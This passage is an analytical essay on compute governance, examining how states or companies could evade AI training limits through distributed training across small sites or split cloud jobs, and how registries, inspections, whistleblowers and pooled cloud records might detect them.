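The diversions described so far take place in data centres that inspectors can visit. A violator could also train one model across many undeclared sites, each small enough to stay under the capacity threshold. This is a form of compute structuring, the practice of dividing a workload so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. MIRI's draft agreement forbids it, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that an operator caught with one small site could deny that it was part of anything larger.

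### Why large runs needed one closely wired cluster

In ordinary training, the chips work on different pieces of data, combine their results into one update of the model, and only then go on to the next pieces, so one slow or broken chip holds up all the others. The chips exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second for links inside a server and tens for links between servers.

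The public internet is far too slow for training a large model across many small clusters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, over connections that upload at 60 Mbit/s. Exchanging a single update would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years. A government that knew of every closely wired cluster could therefore assume it knew of every place where a large run might happen. Barnett names this as one of two conditions for a training threshold to work, the other being that models trained below the threshold remain harmless.

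Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo weaken the assumption, because each site trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates only occasionally.

The cost is that the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the combined model learns less from the same amount of compute. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight did as much harm as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase did the same harm, the extra compute needed to match a single cluster would be

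**compute multiplier = 1.5^(log₈ of the number of sites)**

This gives 2.25 for 64 sites and about 6 for 10,000. Only the figure for eight sites comes from experiments.

Large companies are interested in the same methods for a different reason. Few places can supply enough electricity for their biggest projects. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run divided among about a dozen sites. Each would draw about 800 megawatts, so it would be easy to see in satellite images. Google DeepMind has tried the method at a smaller scale. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, and that its method scored 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training. Such runs make it harder to tell where a model was trained, but they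 do not hide any chips.

### What open projects have achieved

The largest documented run over the public internet is Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 4.8×10^23 FLOP. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join, and about 20 participants took part at a time. (BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) counts more than 70, probably because participants came and went.)

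The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023 scored 65.6% after training on nearly twice as many tokens. It did slightly worse than Llama 2 on several other tests, and Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't fully controlled, since the models also differed in data and training methods. Still, a run of this size produced a competent model despite slow connections.

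Avraham and colleagues published a newer but smaller run in July. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, mostly using consumer graphics chips, trained Pluralis-8B at 63% of the efficiency of a conventional cluster. The table compares both runs and INTELLECT-1, an earlier project, with the estimate of 5×10^26 FLOP for the largest training runs.

| Run | Participants | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the largest runs |
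|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14, with about 8 H100s each | 6×10^22 | 0.012% |
| Covenant-72B | About 20, with at least 8 B200s each | 4.8×10^23 | 0.1% |
| Pluralis-8B | 330 in all, mostly with consumer chips | 2.6×10^22 | 0.005% |

0G Labs (2026) says that it trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025 and calls it the largest decentralized model on record. That ranking is by parameter count, but training compute also depends on the number of tokens. BlockEden.xyz reported in April that the network behind Covenant-72B was planning a model with a trillion parameters. As of late November 2026, Covenant-72B still appeared to be the largest completed run of its kind by total compute.

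These results are weaker evidence about evasion than they may seem. Every participant in Covenant-72B would have had to register under MIRI's draft, which sets the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so each participant's eight B200s counted as about 18. INTELLECT-1 used sites below the threshold, but its total training compute was about a seventeenth of the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Nobody has publicly trained a model above that limit from sites that small. All three projects also recruited openly and had nothing to hide from inspectors.

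### The distance to the frontier

The reference cluster could do all the training computation for Covenant-72B in less than three and a half hours. In *ImportAI 449*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts the run's roughly 160 chips with the tens or hundreds of thousands used for a frontier model. He still thinks the technology is important to track, because it could move AI development away from a few companies with enormous clusters.

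Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralized runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs have grown fivefold. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. At 20-fold growth, a run of about 4×10^24 FLOP should have followed Covenant-72B by late November, but none seems to have appeared. Records come at irregular intervals, though, so eight months without one does not show that growth has slowed.

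Epoch AI doubts that decentralized training projects can gather enough chips to catch up this decade. It compares them with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins and at its peak could have performed about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, and with Bitcoin, whose network contains about $30 billion of equipment. From these comparisons, it estimates that the largest decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold.

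That forecast applies to projects that have to attract volunteers or investors. A government could buy the chips and order its own staff to run them, so its difficulty would be secrecy rather than recruitment. It would also only need to exceed an agreement's limit, which may be far below the frontier.

### What the modelling adds

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Robi Rahman of MIRI used a simulator based on published experiments to study secret training across small clusters. The simulations indicate that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold using only sites below the registration limit, at a cost that rises steeply with the threshold.

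This is an extrapolation, because the simulator's main efficiency figures come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and at most 16 billion parameters. Rahman extends them to models 10 to 300 times larger and to as many as 250 times more copies. Covenant-72B later provided a check, and it did better than the simulator's assumptions. Its participants spent 94.5% of their time computing, so they lost little time waiting for data. But it had only about 20 participants, so it is weak evidence about networks of hundreds or thousands of sites.

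Rahman makes some assumptions that favour the violator. He assumes that enough good training data exists for the largest runs, that every site finishes its work on time, and that the operation can run undetected for two years. He considers the general finding robust but the exact values very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

The two-year figure comes from a formula for the longest run worth starting. It extends the earlier point about waiting for better methods to improvements in chips and budgets:

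**longest worthwhile run in years = 1 ÷ (ln *h* + ln *a* + ln *s*)**

Here *h*, *a* and *s* are the factors for yearly improvement in hardware and algorithms and growth in spending, respectively. With current factors of 1.37, 3 and 3.5, the limit is about four and a half months. If an agreement slowed them to 1.06, 1.5 and 1.03, the limit would be about two years. A longer run would give inspectors more time to find it, but shortening the run would take more chips and usually more sites.

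### A limit on memory

A site that trains a copy of a model has to hold the copy and the intermediate results in its chips' memory. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a threshold based on speed alone lets a small site train a larger model than intended. In April 2026, MIRI therefore proposed adding a memory criterion to the draft's definition of a cluster. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

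A violator who stayed under both limits could train a smaller model at each site, but a small model gains less and less from further training. The violator could instead divide each copy of the model among several sites, but this adds traffic between them and loses efficiency. Rahman estimates that the memory criterion would require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and raise the cost of a secret run of 10^25 FLOP by roughly 50%. MIRI's announcement, published before the paper, said the cost would nearly double. Both figures come from the simulator, so they share its uncertainty.

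A 50% increase in cost would not stop a government, so the increase in the number of sites is more useful for detection. Five times as many sites means more buildings, deliveries and technicians, and more chances for somebody to notice one of them.

Rahman expects the criterion to place little burden on lawful users, since ordinary research workstations and standard eight-chip servers with 640 GB fall well below it. The burden may grow, however, because some chips about as fast as an H100 already have 144 GB of memory, and a laboratory could own at most eight of those without registering. The draft's technical body would have to decide whether to raise the limit as chip memory grows. Raising it would also let violators train larger models at each site.

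Barnett thinks a memory limit might be enough. If it is not, governments could lower the threshold for unmonitored clusters, but they would have to track chips more intrusively and inspect many more harmless owners.

### Finding the chips, the money and the people

Satellites and power grids reveal little about a site with a dozen or so chips, so inspectors would have to look for what a network of such sites needs. Rahman rated six countermeasures:

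| Countermeasure | Against non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Memory criterion | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

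The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and none of the six rates high against a state.

A registry is particularly useful here because distributed training uses compute less efficiently and therefore needs more chips. MIRI expects the parties to locate a very large share of existing chips when the agreement begins, leaving few for a secret network. If chips could also report their location, a large number that stopped reporting at once would be a warning sign. But many chips already in use cannot support location checks, and they would remain a gap in the system until they wear out. Douillard also reports that one training run can combine different generations of chips without losing quality, so a violator could add old, unregistered chips to newer ones.

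Financial records could show who bought the equipment. Rahman compares this with how banks and regulators detect customers who split their payments to avoid triggering reports. Secret runs would cost from millions to billions of dollars, depending on the threshold, and he thinks the larger purchases would be easy to detect in a market economy. Detection would be harder where the government making the purchases also controls the banks.

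Renting chips leaves records too, but each cloud company sees only those of its own customers. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approaches a threshold. A customer could stay below the warning level at several companies at once, so the companies or an inspectorate would have to combine the records.

An operation that needs more people is more likely to have a whistleblower. One data centre can run with a small, trusted team, but hundreds of sites need technicians to install and repair equipment, and any of them could report what they saw. Rahman suggests rewarding people who report unauthorized training. He would copy the programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalty, and extend the idea behind the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate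 has passed and which would offer similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports. Such a programme would work with the chips already in use, but it would be much weaker against a foreign government that could punish informants and their families.

Inspectors could follow up such reports with challenge inspections, which give the inspected party little notice. Rahman sees a precedent in the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear sites under their last arms treaty. Equipment or records at one site might lead inspectors to the others. He recommends visiting all suspected sites at the same time, because training runs that use newer methods can continue after losing some sites.

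The training method also affects what inspectors would find. In Covenant-72B, every participant held a complete copy of the model, so inspectors would have found the full weights at any single site. In the system that Avraham and colleagues built, each participant only ever holds part of the model. Inspectors who raided one such site could learn that training was going on, but perhaps not which model was being trained or how much compute its training had already used.

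### Why watching or slowing the internet would do little

Sites that train one model together have to communicate, and inspectors might try to detect this traffic from outside. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns, though competent adversaries might avoid them. Rahman is more pessimistic, because most traffic is encrypted and providers can see only how much data moves and where it goes. A site's traffic could also be less than an average American household connection can carry, and the operator could vary its timing without slowing the training. He leaves open whether further research could find a usable signal.

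Bandwidth caps fail politically because governments would have to slow everyone's internet to far below its present speed. In the simulator, very slow connections make a secret run many times more expensive, but an operator with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips at a site can easily pay for a fast connection, and providers have too many customers to check them all. The limits that Scher and Thiergart propose inside declared data centres avoid this problem, because inspectors know where the cables are and can restrict them without affecting anyone else.

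### Whether small sites would stay hidden

Ansari counts distributed training among the main threats to compute governance. He also warns that production of advanced chips may spread beyond the few manufacturers that now make nearly all of them before better monitoring hardware is ready. Rahman says the enforcement gap is growing and existing technical measures are insufficient, but he concludes that a chip registry, whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together make secret networks detectable again. MIRI goes further and considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret.

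MIRI is confident partly because it assumes a violator would need tens of thousands of sites. That is plausible for a secret run near the frontier, which would require a large workforce and spending that few organizations could hide, but much less plausible for a run at the draft's own limit of 10^24 FLOP. As calculated earlier, a single site with 16 H100s could reach that limit in two years, so a few sites working together could pass it much sooner. A violator using so few sites would have little to buy and would need few people who might reveal the run.

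Chip scarcity also makes high thresholds harder to evade than low ones. A single cluster of 160 H100s would take two years to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. Even if spreading the run over many clusters took six times as many chips, the total would be fewer than 1,000, or about 0.15% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. A registry could miss that many chips even if it accounted for almost all the others.

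Epoch AI similarly concludes that rules enforced through large data centres cannot cover models small enough for decentralized projects to train. Judging by Covenant-72B, the limit for projects that operate openly is about 5×10^23 FLOP of training compute. The limit for secret projects is unknown, because nobody has tested how many sites a government could run before an employee, a supplier or a foreign intelligence service exposed them.

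## Why several layers of detection can miss a divided violation

No agreement would rely on a single way of finding hidden sites. It would combine registration, inspections, informants and the other layers listed at the start, hoping that one catches what another misses. If the layers work independently and detect a violation with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, then

**chance of missing it = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …**

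Three layers, each with an 85% chance of detecting a violation, would together miss only 0.3% of violations. Baker and colleagues count on this redundancy and argue that each of their six layers, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself. But they designed the layers for activity that uses thousands of AI chips for several months.

Each probability in the formula depends on the size of what inspectors are looking for. Satellite images show large buildings, power records show large loads, and a registry that starts at 16 chips has no entries for anything smaller. A violator who replaces one large site with many small ones can therefore lower all the probabilities together.

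Suppose each of three layers has an 85% chance of detecting a secret project at one large site, but only a 5% chance if the violator divides the project among small sites. Together, the layers would have a 99.7% chance of detecting the project at the large site and a 14% chance at the small ones. If both arrangements are equally likely, the overall chance is 57%. An inspectorate might instead give each layer its average chance, 45%, and calculate that the three together would catch 83% of violations. That figure is too high because dividing the project weakens all three layers at once. A violator who understands this will choose the small sites, so the inspectorate should plan on 14%.

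### More sites, more chances of discovery

The 5% in that example may be too pessimistic, since every extra site gives inspectors another opportunity. If they have the same independent chance *p* of finding each of *N* sites, then

**chance of finding at least one site = 1 − (1 − p)^N**

With a 2% chance per site, two sites give about 4% and 100 sites give 87%.

Dividing a violation therefore lowers *p* but raises *N*. For a violator who hides as many chips as the reference cluster has, the table shows how small *p* can become before the inspectorate's overall chance of detection falls below 90%. The third column gives MIRI's judgement of how hard such sites are to find, taken from its notes on a draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website.

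| Sites | Chips at each | Difficulty of finding one | Chance per site needed for 90% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | Easy | 90% |
| 10 | 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 21% |
| 100 | 1,000 | Unclear | 2.3% |
| 2,000 | 50 | Possibly quite difficult | 0.12% |

Splitting a whole reference cluster into 2,000 sites of 50 chips each looks like a poor strategy by this arithmetic. Even if inspectors had only about a 1 in 870 chance of finding any particular site, they would probably find at least one.

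But a smaller violation needs fewer sites. In the earlier example of a run of 10^25 FLOP, the violator needed fewer than 1,000 chips, which would fit into about 60 sites of 16 H100s. If inspectors had a 0.12% chance of finding each site, they would have only a 7% chance of finding at least one. To reach 90%, they would need a chance of almost 4% per site, even though these sites are smaller and harder to find than those with 50 chips. All 60 sites would also be below the registration limit, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* examined this kind of arrangement.

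As a rough rule, dividing a violation among smaller sites helps the violator only if the chance of finding a site falls faster than its size. Division makes no difference when inspectors check a random sample of items. In the plutonium store, inspectors who measured 175 of the 400 cans had a 90% chance of finding at least one empty can if four were empty, and a 44% chance if only one was. If the violator instead emptied one can in each of four identical stores, and inspectors measured 175 cans at each, their chance of finding at least one empty can would still be 90%.

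A registration threshold is much worse for inspectors, because the chance of detecting a site drops to zero just below the limit, however many sites there are. Dividing a violation among more sites probably makes informants more likely to expose it, because even a small site needs technicians, so the chance of a leak at each site should fall more slowly than its number of chips. An agreement that has to detect small clusters therefore needs at least one layer of detection that depends on the number of sites, not just their size.

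### Linked sites

The formula for *N* sites assumes that each site is discovered independently. In practice, many sites would share a supplier, a paymaster or a team of technicians. Suppose the violator runs 100 sites in five groups of 20, and inspectors find either a whole group or none of it. If the chance of finding any given site is still 2%, the chance of finding at least one falls from 87% to about 10%. Inspectors find two sites on average in both cases, but with linked sites they usually find nothing and occasionally find at least 20.

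A violator can trade one of these risks for the other. Using separate suppliers and staff for each site would prevent one informant from exposing the whole network, but it would raise toward 87% the chance that somebody finds a first site.

MIRI expects that inspecting that first site might uncover evidence connecting it to the others, but acknowledges that an operator can send misleading traffic to make this harder. Without such evidence, the site may look like any other small cluster. Suppose a country has 10,000 small clusters, of which 100 belong to a secret network, and inspectors look for a pattern of steady training with regular exchanges of data. If 90% of the secret clusters and 5% of the others fit the pattern, inspectors will find 585 matches, of which only 90, or 15%, belong to the network. A common buyer, or nearly identical model weights at two sites, would be much stronger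 evidence than this pattern.

One site's compute may also be too small to matter by itself. If inspectors raided one of the 60 sites halfway through a two-year run, its 16 H100s would have performed about 5×10^23 FLOP, half the amount at which MIRI's draft bans training. All 60 sites together would have performed about 3×10^25 FLOP. Inspectors who judged each site separately could find several and still not record a violation.

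### Borrowed plutonium and the whole state

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem with material that moves between facilities. A violator could take four cans from one of two plutonium stores, each with 400 declared cans. Before inspectors visit that store, the violator replaces the missing cans with four borrowed from the second store, then returns them before inspectors go there. Both stores pass even if inspectors measure every can, so the detection probability at each store is zero and doing the same inspections more thoroughly would not help.

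The IAEA responds by inspecting both places at the same time, or so close together that nobody can move the cans between inspections. It can also treat all the facilities in a state that hold a certain kind of material as one zone and plan its inspections for the whole zone. For chips, inspectors could notice an identity key that appeared at two sites, but only if they kept a common list of the keys they read.

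Borrowing can conceal a diversion within declared facilities, but a state can also spread the steps of making a weapon across declared and undeclared sites. The criteria that the IAEA developed between 1988 and 1995 set how often and how intensively it inspected each type of facility, regardless of the state. They did not deal well with secret sites. After undeclared nuclear activities were discovered in some states, the agency began in 1993 to strengthen its checks on whether declarations were complete. In the early 2000s it started to plan inspections for each state as a whole.

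Its main tool for this is acquisition-path analysis. Analysts work out the plausible routes by which a state could obtain one SQ of material in metal form, without judging whether it intends to. One such route has three steps:

1. The state diverts spent fuel that it has declared.
2. It secretly separates the plutonium at a declared facility.
3. It turns the plutonium into metal at a secret location.

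If a route to a violation had three steps, and inspectors had independent chances of 30%, 40% and 20% of detecting them, they would have a 66% chance of detecting at least one. They can compare this route with others and put more effort into the one where a violator would be hardest to catch.

The calculation is the same as for layers, but it counts steps that the violator cannot skip. Anyone who wants to train one model on many chips has to obtain the chips, pay for them, install them, and combine the results into a single set of weights, however small the sites are. An inspectorate that planned around these steps would watch purchases and exchanges of data as closely as buildings. It could still miss a small network, but it would not depend on any one site being large enough to notice.

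### Compute structuring among cloud customers

A violator who rents chips instead of hiding them can divide the work among accounts or cloud companies. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, divide this practice into three categories and propose a way to detect each:

| Category | What the customer does | What inspectors look for |
|---|---|---|
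| Sequential | Cuts one training run into consecutive jobs, each starting from the weights the last one produced | Consecutive jobs that together exceed the limit |
| Disaggregated | Runs parts of the training at the same time under several accounts and periodically combines the results | Simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data |
| Masked | Makes training resemble other work, such as weather simulation | Amounts of compute, speeds or bandwidths that are high enough for training |

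They consider the sequential kind the simplest and cheapest for the customer, because the training itself hardly changes.

Seferis and Fist's method assumes that fewer than ten companies can host the largest training runs. It also assumes that these companies record the chips, running time and network traffic of each job, but not the customer's code or data, that they check who their customers are, and that they report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using identifiers instead of names. Companies already do most of this, but the reporting exists only in part. Seferis and Fist consider reporting technically easy but politically difficult, since the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a procedure.

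The idea of adding up each customer's chip-hours goes back to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), which also called for cloud companies to work together against evasion. Seferis and Fist turn that idea into a two-stage procedure.

Cloud companies first classify each job. A job counts as training if the customer declares it as such. Otherwise the company compares the job's total compute, its speed and the bandwidth between its servers with three thresholds. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above only some of them counts as possible training. The compute threshold at this stage has to be far below the legal limit, because a customer may have divided the run. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

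The central body then gathers each customer's training and possible training jobs across all companies. It adds up the jobs that ran one after another, adds up simultaneous jobs that exchanged more than a set amount of data, and then combines both kinds. If the total or the average speed is too high in any period, it flags the customer for inspection.

Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and a customer runs four consecutive jobs of 3×10^25 each, two at one cloud company and one each at two others. No company sees more than 6×10^25, but the combined total is 1.2×10^26. Running two jobs before New Year and two after would not help the customer, because the procedure checks every possible period.

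#### Why three years counts as safe

Seferis and Fist aim to slow hidden training runs rather than make them impossible. They assume that most runs take around 100 days and that a developer will want to finish within about 18 months, because the model would otherwise be out of date. They call the result "effectively safe" if detection forces violators to take three years or more.

The speed threshold depends on how long a customer would take to perform 10^26 FLOP. Finishing in three years requires about 10^18 FLOP/s, or some 2,700 H100s at 40% utilization. Finishing in 18 months requires about 5,300 H100s. The central body can therefore notice a customer who is using chips at a dangerous rate long before the total reaches 10^26 FLOP.

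The three-year limit makes sense if the danger lies in having one of the most advanced models. It is less convincing for an agreement that forbids a fixed capability, because a model finished three years late still has that capability. A government might also be willing to wait longer than a company would.

#### When detection fails

Seferis and Fist note that their method would miss a divided run if the simultaneous jobs hardly needed to exchange data, because nothing in the records would link them. For instance, a developer might train specialized parts of a model independently and join them at the end. Detection would be even harder if the parts could be very small, since a hundred jobs, each a hundredth of the run, are easier to overlook than ten jobs that are each a tenth of it.

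They thought this unlikely for the largest models. The experiments they cite reduced communication about 500-fold, but used models with at most a billion parameters and only four servers of eight chips each. At the scale of a leading model, they argue, even a thousandfold reduction would leave a large flow of data at regular intervals, which would be suspicious because ordinary training does not require exchanging data with the outside.

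Part of this argument is out of date, because Covenant-72B, which was at least 72 times larger than the models in those experiments, was trained successfully over ordinary internet connections. Its participants still exchanged updates regularly, so if they had rented their chips from companies that pooled their records, the method could in principle have linked them. Nobody has yet shown that a leading model can be trained without such exchanges.

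Relying on customer identity looks like a weaker point. The central body adds up the jobs of one customer, so it would never combine jobs by two customers who appeared unrelated. Ansari describes identity checks that cover a customer's real owners, key staff and stated purpose. These checks might expose a shell company, but would be less effective against a government that can issue its own documents.

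Billing records also leave out anyone who trains on their own chips, including the cloud companies themselves. Seferis and Fist argue from assumptions and do not test their method on real customers' records. The method could make structuring much harder for an ordinary company that rents chips, but it offers little protection against a state with its own data centres.

### The comparison with bank deposits

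Seferis and Fist take the term "structuring" from finance, where it means splitting a large transaction to avoid a report. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, so a customer with $54,000 might make six deposits of $9,000. The rule would be nearly useless if banks looked at each deposit separately, so they have to add up the cash deposits that they know one person made on the same day. Splitting deposits to avoid a report is also an offence in itself.

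The comparison with cash deposits supports pooling records, but pooling is less accurate for computing. Six deposits of $9,000 always add up to $54,000, whereas six training jobs add up to one large run only if they contribute to the same model. A university whose departments train twelve unrelated models with 10^25 FLOP each has used 1.2×10^26 FLOP, though no single run came near 10^26. To tell a divided run from unrelated ones, inspectors need to know whether one job started from another's weights or exchanged data with it, and billing records do not show the weights.

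Splitting a deposit costs only time, whereas dividing a training run among distant sites can waste compute, which leaves more chip-hours in the records.

### Totals across sites, owners and time

A threshold that applies separately to each site, owner or year leaves a gap that grows with their number. Under MIRI's draft, a thousand owners could each keep 16 H100s without registering them. If they worked together without losing efficiency, their 16,000 chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in 18 days. Nuclear safeguards avoid this gap by capping the total amount of material that the IAEA can exempt in each state, at 1 kg for plutonium. An agreement on compute could similarly cap the total number of unregistered chips in a country, although this would require an estimate of how many there were.

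Staged deadlines can also create gaps in detection. MIRI's notes on If Anyone Builds It discuss giving states ten days to declare and centralize data centres with more than 100,000 chips, and another 30 days for those with more than 10,000. This would match the pace at which intelligence services could find the data centres, but MIRI concedes that it might give states more opportunity to hide chips. An owner of 50,000 chips would have up to 40 days to divide them.

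Inspectors should not replace separate checks with one total, however. Suppose they keep compute balances for four clusters with equal and independent errors, allow a total false-alarm probability of 5%, and face a diversion of 3.3 times the standard deviation of one balance:

| How the violator takes it | Alarm from four separate tests | Alarm from one test of the total |
|---|---|---|
| All from one cluster | 86% | 50% |
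| A quarter from each cluster | 28% | 50% |

Testing the total across all four clusters can catch a loss divided among them, but the total includes every cluster's errors, so this test is worse at finding a loss concentrated in one cluster. Inspectors therefore need to test both the total and the individual clusters, and they have to split the allowed false-alarm rate between the two, as they do between tests for sudden and slow losses.

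#### What pooling costs

A central record of who uses how much compute would be valuable to spies and competitors. Seferis and Fist would replace names with identifiers, but each customer would need the same identifier at every company so that its usage could be totaled, and someone would have to be able to link identifiers to real customers. A customer with 50,000 chips would also be easy to recognize without a name. Governments would be reluctant to include military and intelligence work, but any exempt account would be an obvious place to hide a run. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate limits could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power in whoever holds the data.

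Pooling also produces false alarms. Seferis and Fist prefer them to missed violations and expect the burden to be modest, because few companies can afford to train a leading model. That expectation is reasonable for a limit of 10^26 FLOP, where the speed threshold is about 2,700 H100s. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same three-year rule gives a threshold of 27 H100s, which would cover many universities and small companies.

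Nobody knows the error rates well enough to estimate how many of these customers inspectors would wrongly suspect. Ansari reports that classifiers have recognized AI training with 95% accuracy when customers cooperated, but were less accurate when customers divided training among cloud companies. He found no published false-alarm rate for methods based on power use. If a classifier wrongly flagged 5% of 2,000 honest customers, inspectors would have to investigate 100 of them, perhaps to find one or two violators.

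Cloud companies could limit the intrusion by reporting only customers above a minimum amount of compute, but this would create another threshold to stay under. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP and a reporting minimum of 1% of that limit, a violator would need a little over 100 false identities, each using just under 10^23 FLOP. Lowering the minimum to 0.1% would raise the number of identities to more than 1,000. But going by MIRI's estimate that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, the central record would then include every customer who spent about $10,000 or more.
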